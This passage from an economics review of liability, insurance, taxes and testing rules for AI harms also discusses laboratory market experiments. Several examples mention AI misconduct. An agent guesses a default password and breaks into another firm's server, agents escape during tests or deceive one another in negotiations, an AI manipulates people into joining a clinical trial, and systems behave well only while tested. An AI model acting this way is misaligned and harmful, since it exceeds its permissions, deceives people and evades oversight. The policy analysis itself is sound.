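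Manufacturers therefore offer solvent customers an even safer product that costs 7 to make. Solvent customers prefer it because it lowers their expected damages, while customers without assets gain nothing by switching. The extra 2 of spending prevents less than 2 of harm. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is still better when many customers are insolvent, but that holding only customers liable is better when few are.

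A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid some litigation costs and could correct the amount sold, but it wouldn't by itself give manufacturers enough reason to design safer products. Hay and Spier also leave open how far liability should extend along the supply chain. Timothy McVeigh's Oklahoma City bomb combined fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck from different companies. An AI agent may similarly combine one company's model with another's software and a third's servers. Making a supplier cover the shortfall also works only if the supplier can pay, and it may not be able to pay for the largest harms.

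### When customers can't see how accurate the system is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies customers who can't see how much a developer has spent on accuracy. The customer is an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who uses generative AI to choose between a safe course of action and a risky one. The AI sometimes hallucinates, producing plausible but false output, and a bad choice harms a patient, a defendant or the user of a building. These victims may have a contract with the expert, but they are outside the expert's contract with the developer.

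The expert earns nothing from the safe course and *V* from the risky one. With probability *q*, however, the circumstances are bad, and the risky course then causes the victim harm *H* and damages the expert's reputation by *d*. The AI's recommendation rests on sound information with probability *p* and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. The expert can check the recommendation at a cost of *k*, and a check exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. Everyone knows the baseline value of *p* that existing technology provides. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the expert can't observe the improvement.

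If the expert is liable, she checks the AI's work and acts on it in the way that is best for society, because she pays for all of the harm. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because the expert won't pay more for an improvement she can't see and the developer owes nothing to the victims. If the developer is liable instead, it has a reason to improve the system, but the expert has less reason to check it because the developer will pay for her mistakes.

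Liability to outsiders gives the customer a reason to want a safer system, but, as with other credence goods, she must be able to verify its quality to be sure of getting what she pays for. De Chiara and colleagues show that if everyone could see the AI's accuracy, making the expert liable would be enough to produce the best outcome, as in Hay and Spier's model.

One illustration in the paper uses *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 30%, *m* = 80% and *k* = 0.2. With these values, the formulas imply that a liable expert checks favourable recommendations whenever *p* is between about 14% and 89%. If the developer is liable instead, the expert never checks. The table compares the two rules at different baselines, counting the gains to the expert and developer after all damages.

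| Baseline *p* | *p* if the developer is liable | Total gain, expert liable | Total gain, developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

At the lower baseline, the expert's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements, but the order reverses at a baseline of about 65%. These figures have no empirical basis, but De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads her to check, and that making the developer liable is always better once the baseline is high enough. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

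If experts become better at catching errors, the developer may spend less on accuracy because it can rely on their checks. Making the developer liable can lead an expert to avoid a useful AI system if she worries about her reputation and knows she wouldn't check its output. De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer pay only if the expert has checked. Experts then check too much, partly to make the developer pay. Once the AI is accurate enough that they stop checking, the developer owes nothing and stops investing in accuracy.

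The model assumes that a person can usefully check the AI's recommendation before acting on it. That assumption fits a doctor reading a diagnosis better than a freight company whose agent works overnight without approval. Checking the table of prices wouldn't have revealed the break-in, because the prices were correct. If the customer's checks can't catch the harmful behaviour, the main reason for making the customer liable no longer applies, and under the model the developer should be liable instead. But De Chiara and colleagues assume that both parties can pay in full, and say that the best rule would change if either could not.

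In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) would give unwilling victims a claim against both the developer and the deployer, the person or firm that puts the agent to use. A patient may not know that an AI system read their scan, and a cyclist may not know that software is driving a nearby car, so neither can take precautions. Herbosch would make the deployer's duty of care depend on how much the developer has disclosed, which would give the developer a reason to explain the system's limits.

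Herbosch also gives an argument against charging developers and deployers for all the harm. Some of the benefits of AI go to people who don't pay for it. A safer self-driving car, for example, protects other road users, and its accidents may help the developer make later cars safer. Full liability could discourage such systems, so Herbosch suggests society might cover part of the harm through insurance schemes or subsidies. This argument works well for a car that replaces more dangerous drivers, but it is much weaker for the freight company's agent, whose benefits go almost entirely to the company.

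### Bargaining instead of liability

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain over harm whichever side the law favours. In the example of the safety feature, a bystander with no legal claim expects to lose 10, so he could pay the customer between 5 and 10 to install the feature, and both would gain. If the customer were liable, he would buy the feature without being paid. The customer installs the feature in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it. This conclusion depends on the parties being able to find each other, agree and enforce the agreement at little cost.

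Developers and their customers already have a contract, so a cost that the law imposes on one of them can often reach the other through the price, as the cost of 7 did under residual liability. Herbosch accepts that different firms in an AI supply chain may often count as a single actor for this reason. But he says that the evidence doesn't adequately confirm Coase's theorem, citing 1990 experiments by Kahneman and colleagues, and that the unpredictability of AI systems makes the theorem harder to apply.

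Outsiders' main difficulty is knowing whom to bargain with. To protect itself in advance, the customs broker would have to bargain with every firm whose agent might reach its server. If 1,000 firms run such agents and the broker's expected loss of 10 is spread evenly among them, each firm's agent accounts for 0.01, which is less than the cost of a phone call to the firm.

Free-riding also hinders bargaining when one agent endangers many people. If 1,000 people each expect to lose 0.01, the feature is worth 10 to them together and costs 5, but each would rather let the others pay. Bargaining is even less likely when an agent escapes during a test, because the victims may not know that the agent exists and there is no customer to approach.

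Paying firms for restraint also rewards threats. If brokers paid firms not to run careless agents, anyone could start running one and ask for money to stop. Giving outsiders a legal right to compensation removes this incentive, which is a reason to grant it even where bargaining is easy.

### Could AI agents make bargaining cheap?

Some recent proposals would use AI itself to lower the costs of bargaining. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, presents the idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* as part of a positive vision of living with advanced AI. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, says that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding people to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements, and imagines agents that do all three on people's behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean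 singularity*, also expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but mainly consider agents that search, negotiate and buy for consumers. These consumers already want to make a deal, whereas the broker doesn't know that it needs one.

The idea is most promising where the parties can identify each other and meet repeatedly. A website and a company whose agents visit it every day could have their software agree on how many visits the site can handle and what the company will pay for more. At present, a few cents of damage per visit may be too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If the software could settle the charge in a second, the company would have to take the cost of that damage into account.

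The freight case is harder. The agent could have asked the broker's software for permission before logging in, and the two might have agreed on a fee or a safe way to read the price list. Instead, the agent guessed a default password. The developer would first have to build an agent that recognises other people's property and stops to negotiate, and a customer who bears none of the harm has no selfish reason to pay for that.

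Easy communication doesn't end free-riding either. If 1,000 people's agents negotiate over the feature costing 5, each agent can serve its owner by understating what the feature is worth to him. The agents may also deceive each other, as sellers' agents did in *Toolflation* by exaggerating the quality of their tools. People with better agents would probably get better terms, and those without an agent might not take part.

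If an agent breaks its promise to leave a server alone, the server's owner can recover damages only if someone can be held responsible and has enough money to pay. AI could make it easier to trace the agent and prove the breach, which would help when defendants try to disappear, but a customer with 30 still couldn't pay damages of 100.

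## Models of harm too large to compensate

Under Hay and Spier's residual liability, the manufacturer pays the damages its customer can't, but no other party is liable for what the manufacturer can't pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too, like the customers in Shavell's model. The worst harms from AI could exceed the assets of any company.

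The formula for care shows how this affects a developer's choices. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 1 million if its developer takes no care, which makes the expected harm 10,000. Spending *x* on care divides that chance by 1 + *x*. A developer with assets of 100,000 could pay a tenth of the harm, so it takes as much care as a decision-maker who bears 10% of it. The table shows what happens if the harm is ten or a hundred times larger but the developer's assets stay the same.

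| Size of the harm | Care the developer chooses | Best level of care | Total social cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30.6 | 99 | 347 | 199 |
| 10 million | 30.6 | 315 | 3,193 | 631 |
| 100 million | 30.6 | 999 | 31,653 | 1,999 |

The developer spends 30.6 in every row because it would lose the same 100,000 each time. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a company already facing bankruptcy has no further reason to care how much worse the harm could get. An emergency switch that cut the harm from 100 million to 1 million would be very valuable to society but worth nothing to the developer, which would lose 100,000 either way.

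*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a Future of Life Institute proposal, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm those models cause. More claims would succeed under this rule, but a developer still couldn't pay more than it has.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses the same limit to defend a legal cap on developers' liability, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. It argues that a cap would do little to encourage carelessness, because a firm's solvency usually limits what it pays anyway. This argument works only if the cap is about as high as the firm's assets. In the example, a cap of 10,000 would reduce the developer's spending on care from 30.6 to 9.

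### Testing when nobody knows the harm

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that, unlike the one in the previous example, doesn't know the odds. It chooses how novel to make an algorithm and sells it to *N* households. A more novel algorithm is more useful to its buyers, but its side effects on the whole population are harder to predict. The developer suffers these side effects as any household does, but ignores what they do to everyone else.

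The developer is a monopolist and charges users the full value of the algorithm, so its revenue equals their benefit. It releases the algorithm whenever this revenue exceeds the harm to itself, but society gains only if the revenue exceeds the total harm to the developer and all *N* households. With a million households, the developer accepts about a million times as much harm as it should.

Before a general release, the developer can test the algorithm on a very small group of households. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that this test reveals the harm exactly and that its only drawback is the delay. They then compare several rules.

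Regulatory approval alone doesn't stop developers from making their algorithms too novel, even if the regulator controls testing and permits a release only when the benefits exceed the total harm. The regulator blocks the worst algorithms, but those it approves can still do some harm, and the developer bears almost none of it. Mandatory testing without liability also fails, because a developer that learns of the harm may release the algorithm anyway.

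Full liability makes approval unnecessary. A developer that must compensate everyone it harms earns exactly what society gains, so it chooses the right degree of novelty, tests when testing is worthwhile and withdraws harmful algorithms. But this requires the developer to pay for all the harm, however large. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that never pays more than its revenue.

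In a constructed example, an algorithm would earn its developer 100. It has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of doing harm of 2,000. The expected harm is 200, twice the revenue, so nobody should release the algorithm untested. But the developer can lose no more than its revenue, so it expects to pay 10 in damages and keep 90. Testing first would also leave the developer with 90 on average, but later, so it skips the test.

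The developer would wrongly gamble on releasing the algorithm when the harm is unknown, but it makes the right choice if the law requires the test. When the test shows no harm, it releases the algorithm and keeps 100. When the test shows harm of 2,000, it withdraws the algorithm, because the victims would take all the revenue from a release and the developer would suffer some of the harm itself.

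Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing combined with this limited liability gives the best possible result whenever testing is worthwhile. Testing wastes time when an algorithm is so familiar that society would do better to release it at once. They expect this loss to be small because testing usually takes only a small part of an algorithm's useful life. They also find that when tests are available, society may want more novelty than an unregulated developer would choose, because it can try out risky ideas and withdraw the bad ones.

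The result depends heavily on the accuracy of the test. Suppose the test in the example misses one harmful algorithm in five, and the possible harm is 10,000 instead of 2,000. An algorithm that passes still has about a 2.2% chance of being harmful, so the expected harm is 217, more than the revenue of 100. The developer would release it anyway, because it would expect to pay only about 2 in damages. An AI system that behaves well only during testing would be hard to catch this way. The test must also be harmless, which it wouldn't be if an agent escaped during it.

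The victims must also be able to collect from the revenue. If the owners could take out 30 of the 100 before anybody sued, they would profit from releasing an algorithm that they knew would cause harm of 2,000.

### Charging more for ordinary accidents

Courts could discourage extreme accidents by raising liability for ordinary ones, which are small enough to compensate. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model products, such as self-driving vehicles, whose AI or human user can cause accidents that harm third parties. The AI also creates a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. They find that making AI liable for more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it discourages some research.

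As a hypothetical example, suppose giving a vehicle more autonomy adds 10 to the expected harm from ordinary accidents and 5 to the expected harm from extreme ones, and the manufacturer could pay only 1 of that 5. If it pays the exact damages for ordinary accidents, it expects to pay for 11 of the 15. If courts charge it 1.4 times the damage in ordinary accidents, it expects to pay 14 + 1, the full 15, so it will add autonomy only when the benefits are worth the risk.

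The surcharge also rewards research that reduces both risks in the same proportion. Research that halves them saves society and the manufacturer 7.5 each. But research that removes only the extreme risk saves society 5 and the manufacturer 1. A larger surcharge wouldn't help, because this research doesn't prevent ordinary accidents.

Chen and Hua reach the same conclusion in their model. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and of research that lowers AI's general risk, but no liability rule is fully efficient when research targets the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting extreme risk can do better than liability in that case. The inefficiency of liability rules is a serious problem for AI, since much of the work on preventing loss of control may do little for everyday reliability.

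Hua (2024), in a seminar on the same model, noted that the best liability for an AI differs from that for a human user even when both cause the same loss. In the constructed example, a crash caused by a human driver carries no extreme risk, so there is no reason to add the 40% surcharge.

### When checking costs more than the work

Companies that deploy AI may also stop looking for harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task with AI is falling fast, while the cost of checking the result is falling much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what the paper calls a "runaway risk zone", where firms profit from using unverified systems and other people bear the hidden risk.

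For example, suppose an agent's task costs 1 to run and is worth 10 to the company that orders it. Unchecked, the task does expected harm of 30, of which the company bears 2. Checking the work would prevent the harm but cost 12. The company would lose 3 with a check and gains 7 without one, so it doesn't check, and society as a whole loses 21. If the company had to bear the full 30, it wouldn't run the task until checking became cheaper.

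In De Chiara and colleagues' model, liable experts checked the AI's advice because checking was cheap. Catalini and colleagues expect fewer people to be capable of checking AI, because companies are automating the junior work that used to give people expertise. Like Bauer, they warn that AI checkers may have the same weaknesses as the systems they check. They recommend liability rules that make firms bear extreme risks, and public investment in verification.

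Their argument is a theory of where the economy is heading, and the size of the hidden risk is unknown. The argument also assumes that checking will still depend on people. Software can prove that some mathematics and computer code is correct, and in those cases checking may become as cheap as doing the work. But such a proof would protect outsiders only if somebody specified the harms to look for, and a company that bears 2 of the 30 has little reason to pay for that.

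### Damages that nobody can collect

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or award damages. Weil adds that a smaller catastrophe might also destroy the legal system, and that killing a million people would probably bankrupt the developer. A developer that considers only its legal liability will therefore spend nothing on preventing extinction, whatever the law says it would owe. Its managers' wish to survive gives them some reason to prevent it, but competition can make that reason ineffective.

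Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers to build artificial general intelligence. In a simplified example, the first to deploy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each developer 2,000. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each developer expects the other to deploy if it waits. Deploying first is worth 90 − 200, or −110, on average, and waiting is worth −200, so each prefers to deploy first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

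The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this choice, because each developer faces the same expected loss whoever goes first. The loss cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the 90. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect the result to be bad for them the "suicide region". This region grows with the size of the catastrophe, because developers race under the same conditions as before but more of those races have a negative expected value.

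The cancellation occurs only if the rival would deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Waiting would be worth −100 if it gave somebody time to lower the chance of catastrophe to 5%, and the developer would then wait. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. They can then sustain a safe outcome if the harm from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

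### The cost of estimating the risk wrongly

Making developers pay before a catastrophe happens could avoid the problem, but it requires an estimate of a risk that nobody has observed. In the formula for care, a charge based on a tenth of the true risk has the same effect as assets that cover a tenth of the harm. The next table compares this low charge with a correct one and one that is ten times too high, for a developer that can pay any of the three.

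| Charge compared with the true risk | Spending on care | Remaining harm | Total social cost | Developer's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 31 | 316 | 347 | 62 |
| Correct | 99 | 100 | 199 | 199 |
| Ten times | 315 | 32 | 347 | 631 |

In this formula, setting the charge too low and setting it too high cost society the same amount if the developer goes ahead with the system, but they have opposite effects on whether it does. With the low charge, a developer will release a system worth 100 even though it costs society 347. With the high charge, it will abandon a system worth 400 that it could have made safe enough at a cost of 199.

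### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to charge developers for catastrophes that almost happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to escape human control. The court would therefore make the responsible company pay for the participants' injuries and for the risk of a much larger disaster.

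Penalizing near misses works only if they are far more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and the developer can pay at most $10 billion. American agencies commonly value a life at $10 million, which puts the loss at $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each near miss is enough. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe would have a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, so the expected penalty and the expected harm would both be $1 billion.

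With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the court would have to charge $1 trillion for each near miss, and the developer couldn't pay. Weil uses the same two ratios, 1,000 and ten, and accepts that punitive damages probably won't prevent the most extreme risks if near misses are rare. He suggests that a regulator's approval may then be necessary. Near misses might well be rarest for the most dangerous systems, since a system that understands its situation could behave well until it can succeed.

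Judges and juries would have to estimate the risk using evidence from a single incident. If their estimate were ten times too low, the developer in the formula would leave about three times as much expected harm as it should. An estimate ten times too high would discourage useful systems, but courts couldn't collect $100 billion from a developer with $10 billion. A developer that already stood to lose all its assets would hardly respond to an overestimate, though it would still respond to an underestimate.

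*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. It also says that incidents which reliably indicate a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find, so penalties for them would give developers a confusing signal. Tan doubts that small disasters would slow a race, because the winner would still take everything. This objection is strongest when a disaster costs the developer nothing extra. A penalty large enough to cancel the winner's gains would change the race, if a court could collect it in time.

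### Money posted before deployment

In Tan's scheme, developers put up capital before they deploy a system, so a court doesn't need to find the money later. They do this either through escrow, where a third party holds the capital, or through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. A developer that deploys without a safety certificate forfeits the capital, whether or not any harm follows. This trigger is essential for extinction risks, since forfeiting the capital only after everyone had died would deter a developer no more than damages would.

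Tan argues that the scheme can reduce the risk of extinction even though nobody could enforce a penalty afterwards. The same failure to control a system can cause either a limited disaster or an extreme one, and a developer can't tell in advance which it will be. Stopping uncertified deployment therefore makes both less likely.

Here the certifier must estimate the risk. If it believes a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe when the true chance is 1%, it may issue the certificate, and the developer will get its money back. The developer then has no financial reason to be safer than the certificate requires. If the certifier instead overestimates the risk, people lose the benefits of a safe system while its developer tries to satisfy the standard.

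The regulator must also decide how large the deposit should be. If early deployment is worth 100 to a developer, a deposit of 15 is too small to prevent it, but 150 is enough. A deposit of 1,500 would also work, but smaller developers may be unable to raise the money. In the race that Tan describes, the winner gains a decisive military and economic advantage, which is worth more than any deposit a company could post. Tan therefore combines deposits with agreements to share the prize, which make being first less important.

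The bond market might help estimate the risk, since investors would demand a higher return from a more dangerous developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports this suggestion but doubts that it would work well, because the product is complex and developers know much more than investors do. Investors also have no selfish reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since they would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bond.

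### Taxes on expected harm

A tax on activities that harm other people is called a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it. Such a tax can collect a small fraction of a disaster's cost every year, even though the disaster may never happen. A developer that creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss would owe $10 billion a year under a tax equal to the expected harm. Some developers might be able to pay that, but none could pay $10 trillion after the disaster.

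The tax must depend on how dangerous each system is. A uniform tax on each unit of computing power might reduce the amount of computing, but a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one. In the formula for care, developers spend nothing on care under a fixed tax of any size. If the tax falls as the measured risk falls, they choose the best level, 99, provided that somebody can measure the risk.

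*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* therefore stresses choosing a tax base that authorities can measure. Electricity and water use are easy to measure because utility companies already record them, though it is hard to say which uses count as AI. The likelihood of catastrophe cannot be metered in this way. Developers may also move to countries with lower taxes. The paper presents taxation as a complement to other rules, and one purpose of the tax would be to pay for the auditors and experts regulators need.

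Legislators or a tax agency would have to estimate the risk for every system in advance, without even a near miss as evidence. If the true yearly risk in the example were 1%, the right tax would be $100 billion, and a tax of $10 billion would leave the developer far too careless. If the true risk were 0.01%, the right tax would be $1 billion, and the tax of $10 billion might end a useful business or drive it abroad.

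The developer may also disagree with the tax agency about the risk. In a later version of their model, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that Pigouvian taxes don't produce the best outcome because people have different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Two developers facing the same tax may therefore make very different choices. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy instead.

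*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would have the government cover the uninsurable losses and charge developers a fee based on their risk. The paper argues that this would involve less litigation than Weil's damages and would give developers a clearer idea of which dangers to reduce, if the government could price the risk accurately. The government would return the fees to the industry to fund safety research.

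### What a lower risk of catastrophe is worth

Preventing a catastrophe can be worth a great deal even to people who care only about themselves. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000).

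How much a country should spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time 1% risk, ten years from now, that AI causes human extinction. It also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the part that could be eliminated. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for those ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

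Jones also gives a simple test for whether to spend anything on reducing the risk. By the end of the decade, the rest of an average person's life is worth about 120 years of today's consumption. Multiplying this by the 1% risk, and by the half of that risk that spending could remove, gives 0.6 years of consumption. Multiplying again by 0.5 for the effectiveness of spending, and by ten for the number of years, gives 3, so the first dollar of spending is worth about three dollars.

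If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same calculation gives 0.3, so the first dollar spent is worth only 30 cents and the best amount to spend is zero. A tenfold error in the risk estimate can therefore change the recommended spending from almost a sixth of a society's income to nothing. Jones's baseline is low compared with a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But nobody has good evidence on how far spending could reduce the risk.

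To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for most of the other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, mainly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. When he gave some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4%.

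Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much of its consumption a society would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe. They find that it would give up at least 10%, even with a risk estimate at the bottom of the range among AI experts. Jones, by contrast, calculates the best amount to spend when spending removes only part of the risk.

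These values far exceed anything a developer could owe. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States alone. A developer that expected to lose $1 trillion in assets in an extinction would value the same reduction at $1 billion, less than a three-thousandth as much.

Even a developer that paid for all the harm from its own systems would spend too little on safety research, because other developers could benefit from the results without paying for them. Weil accepts that liability can't solve this problem and suggests prizes and government subsidies. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax could fund the research into extreme risks that liability doesn't reward in Chen and Hua's model, even if it were too crude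 to make any single developer more careful.

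## Laboratory markets with a harmed bystander

To test the theorem that either liability or verifiability is enough, Dulleck and colleagues paid people according to how they traded in a laboratory market.

### Markets in which only the buyer can lose

The 936 participants, all undergraduates, traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem and gained 10 if the seller fixed it. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. A buyer who disliked a seller's prices could refuse to trade, which left each with 1.6.

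Dulleck and colleagues created 16 versions of the market by switching four features on or off. The features were liability, verifiability, competition, which let buyers choose among the four sellers, and reputation, which let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The table shows the four versions without competition or reputation. "Gains achieved" means what buyers and sellers gained from trading, as a share of the most they could have gained.

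| Protection for the buyer | Buyers who traded | Gains achieved | Serious problems left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

The theory predicted no trade without protection and the full gains from trade in the other three versions. The results with liability came fairly close to this prediction, but verifiability had almost no effect.

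The sellers' prices explain much of the failure. Under verifiability, a selfish seller is honest only if the markups are equal, so the two prices should differ by 4, as the costs do. Sellers posted such prices only 4% of the time. They most often chose 6 and 8, which look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each gain 3 on average. But these prices give the seller a markup of 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so a seller earns more by undertreating. Buyers were too trusting and earned about 1.1 per round, less than the 1.6 they could have earned by staying out.

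Competition lowered prices by about 2 and raised the share of unprotected buyers who traded from 45% to 73%, but it didn't make sellers more honest. Undertreatment of unprotected buyers rose from 53% to 73%, although the increase could be due to chance. Reputation brought sellers more trade when buyers had no protection, but they kept undertreating. Competition and reputation therefore did little to stop undertreatment, even though buyers bore the loss themselves and could tell when a treatment had failed.

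Sellers' consciences had a larger effect. A selfish seller would have undertreated every unprotected buyer with a serious problem, but sellers did so in only 53% of cases. In that version, 13 of the 48 sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, giving up money to spare someone else a loss.

That person was always a paying customer, though, because only buyers and sellers had anything to lose. The experiment can't show whether the same sellers would have been as considerate towards a stranger. The liability that worked so well would not have helped a bystander, because it protected only customers.

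### Paying more to spare a stranger

Bartling, Weber and Yao added a bystander, a third participant with no part in the deal, to the market in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). The product was worth 50 to a buyer. A seller could supply a cheap version, which cost the bystander 60, or spend 10 more on a version that harmed nobody. In the basic market, buyers could see which version they were getting, so the externality was the only problem.

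About 45% of the products traded in the Swiss laboratory markets were harmless, and buyers paid a premium for them. If everybody had cared only about their own money, all the products sold would have been harmful. The result is good evidence that customers can protect outsiders even when no law requires it.

Leaving aside any production cost that the two versions share, a harmful sale gives the buyer and seller a combined 50 and costs the bystander 60, for a net loss of 10. A harmless sale produces a net gain of 40. Trade therefore does more good than harm only if more than a fifth of the products sold are harmless.

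| Harmless share of sales | Average joint gain per sale |
|---|---|
| 0%, as self-interest predicts | −10 |
| 16% | −2 |
| 45% | 12.5 |
| 100% | 40 |

The 45% share put the Swiss market a little under halfway between the selfish result and the best one. The 16% in the table comes from a second study, in which Bartling, Weber and Yao compared Zurich with Shanghai. The harmless share was 48% in Zurich and 16% in Shanghai, so in Shanghai the average sale left the three people slightly worse off than no sale. Outside the market, participants in the two countries had shown similar concern for others, so it is hard to explain the gap by one group being more selfish. The gap may depend on what people think is normal when they buy and sell. AI developers sell worldwide, so a result from one city is a poor guide to how all their customers will behave.

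Among the Swiss participants, the harmless products kept much of their market share when more sellers competed and when buyers had limited information. Their share fell by about half, however, when the researchers raised the extra cost of the harmless version to 80% of the surplus, which is the gain that buyer and seller have to divide between them.

These results give a rough idea of how much weight people put on a stranger's loss. In the basic market, a buyer and seller who choose the harmless version give up 10 to save the bystander 60, so together they must count the bystander's loss at a sixth of its size or more. If the surplus is 50 and the extra cost is 80% of it, they give up 40 and must count the loss at two thirds or more. The lock in the freight example falls between these cases, because it costs the freight company $2,500 more than it saves the company and saves strangers $10,000,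 so the company would have to count strangers' losses at a quarter or more. If freight companies behaved like the Swiss participants, and knew as much about the harm, between a fifth and a half of them might pay for the lock, and the rest would leave the broker's server exposed.

In these markets a sale harmed one person, whereas an AI system may do a little harm to each of many people. Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019), in *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, used the same kind of market to compare harm to a single participant with harm spread among many. They again found substantial responsible behaviour, and spreading the harm affected it only slightly. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists this study as the only replication of the 2015 experiment, and as a successful one. Bartling and Weber worked on both studies, so a replication by an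 unconnected team would be useful.

The 2019 result is encouraging for people who each lose a little to spam, leaked data or biased software. It is weaker evidence about a catastrophe for which a billion customers share responsibility, because a laboratory buyer who chose the harmless product knew that her own choice had spared somebody a loss.

### Does trading make people care less?

People may be less considerate when they trade than when they decide alone. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that consumers in the 2015 Swiss experiment made the harmless choice about 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than in the market. The difference was not statistically significant in some analyses.

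Falk and Szech had reported a much larger difference in 2013, using live mice. Their participants watched a video of mice suffocating in poisonous gas and could then earn money by letting a mouse die in the same way. The mice were left over from animal experiments, and laboratories would have killed them if Falk and Szech had not bought the ones that participants saved. Of the people who decided alone, 45.9% were willing to let a mouse die for €10. The share was 75.9% in a market where buyers and sellers bargained over how to divide €20.

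Later experimenters dispute what caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, point out that people deciding alone chose only once, while the traders had ten rounds. Falk and Szech used the lowest price each trader would accept in any round, so a trader who refused in nine rounds and agreed in one counted as willing to kill the mouse.

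To separate the two explanations, Bartling and colleagues had some participants bargain in pairs over 20 Swiss francs and others decide alone, either once or ten times in each case. Anyone who took the money cancelled a donation of 60 francs, the cost of an operation for a leprosy patient in India. In a separate survey, 61 of 62 participants said most people would judge taking the 20 francs and cancelling the operation "somewhat" or "very" inappropriate. Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original gap between deciding once alone and trading repeatedly, but concluded that it was caused by the repetition rather than the market.

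This conclusion is more favorable to markets than to outsiders. The freight company decides repeatedly whether to renew its agent, and if scruples weaken with repetition, it may refuse a careless agent in the first year and accept one in the third. However, ten decisions in an hour and a half may not resemble ten annual renewals, because a company has time between renewals to hear about the broker, and the people deciding may change.

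Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, questioned another part of the evidence, the fall in mouse-market prices over time, which Falk and Szech took as a further sign of moral decay. That market had two more sellers than buyers, and sellers who outnumber buyers will undercut one another whatever they are selling.

Sutter and colleagues ran markets with 640 participants in which each trade divided €21.40 between a buyer and a seller. In half of these markets, a trade also cancelled a donation of the same amount to UNICEF, enough for 100 doses of measles vaccine. When trading harmed nobody, participants completed at least 97% of possible trades on average. They traded less when a trade cancelled a donation. Prices depended mostly on whether there were more buyers or more sellers.

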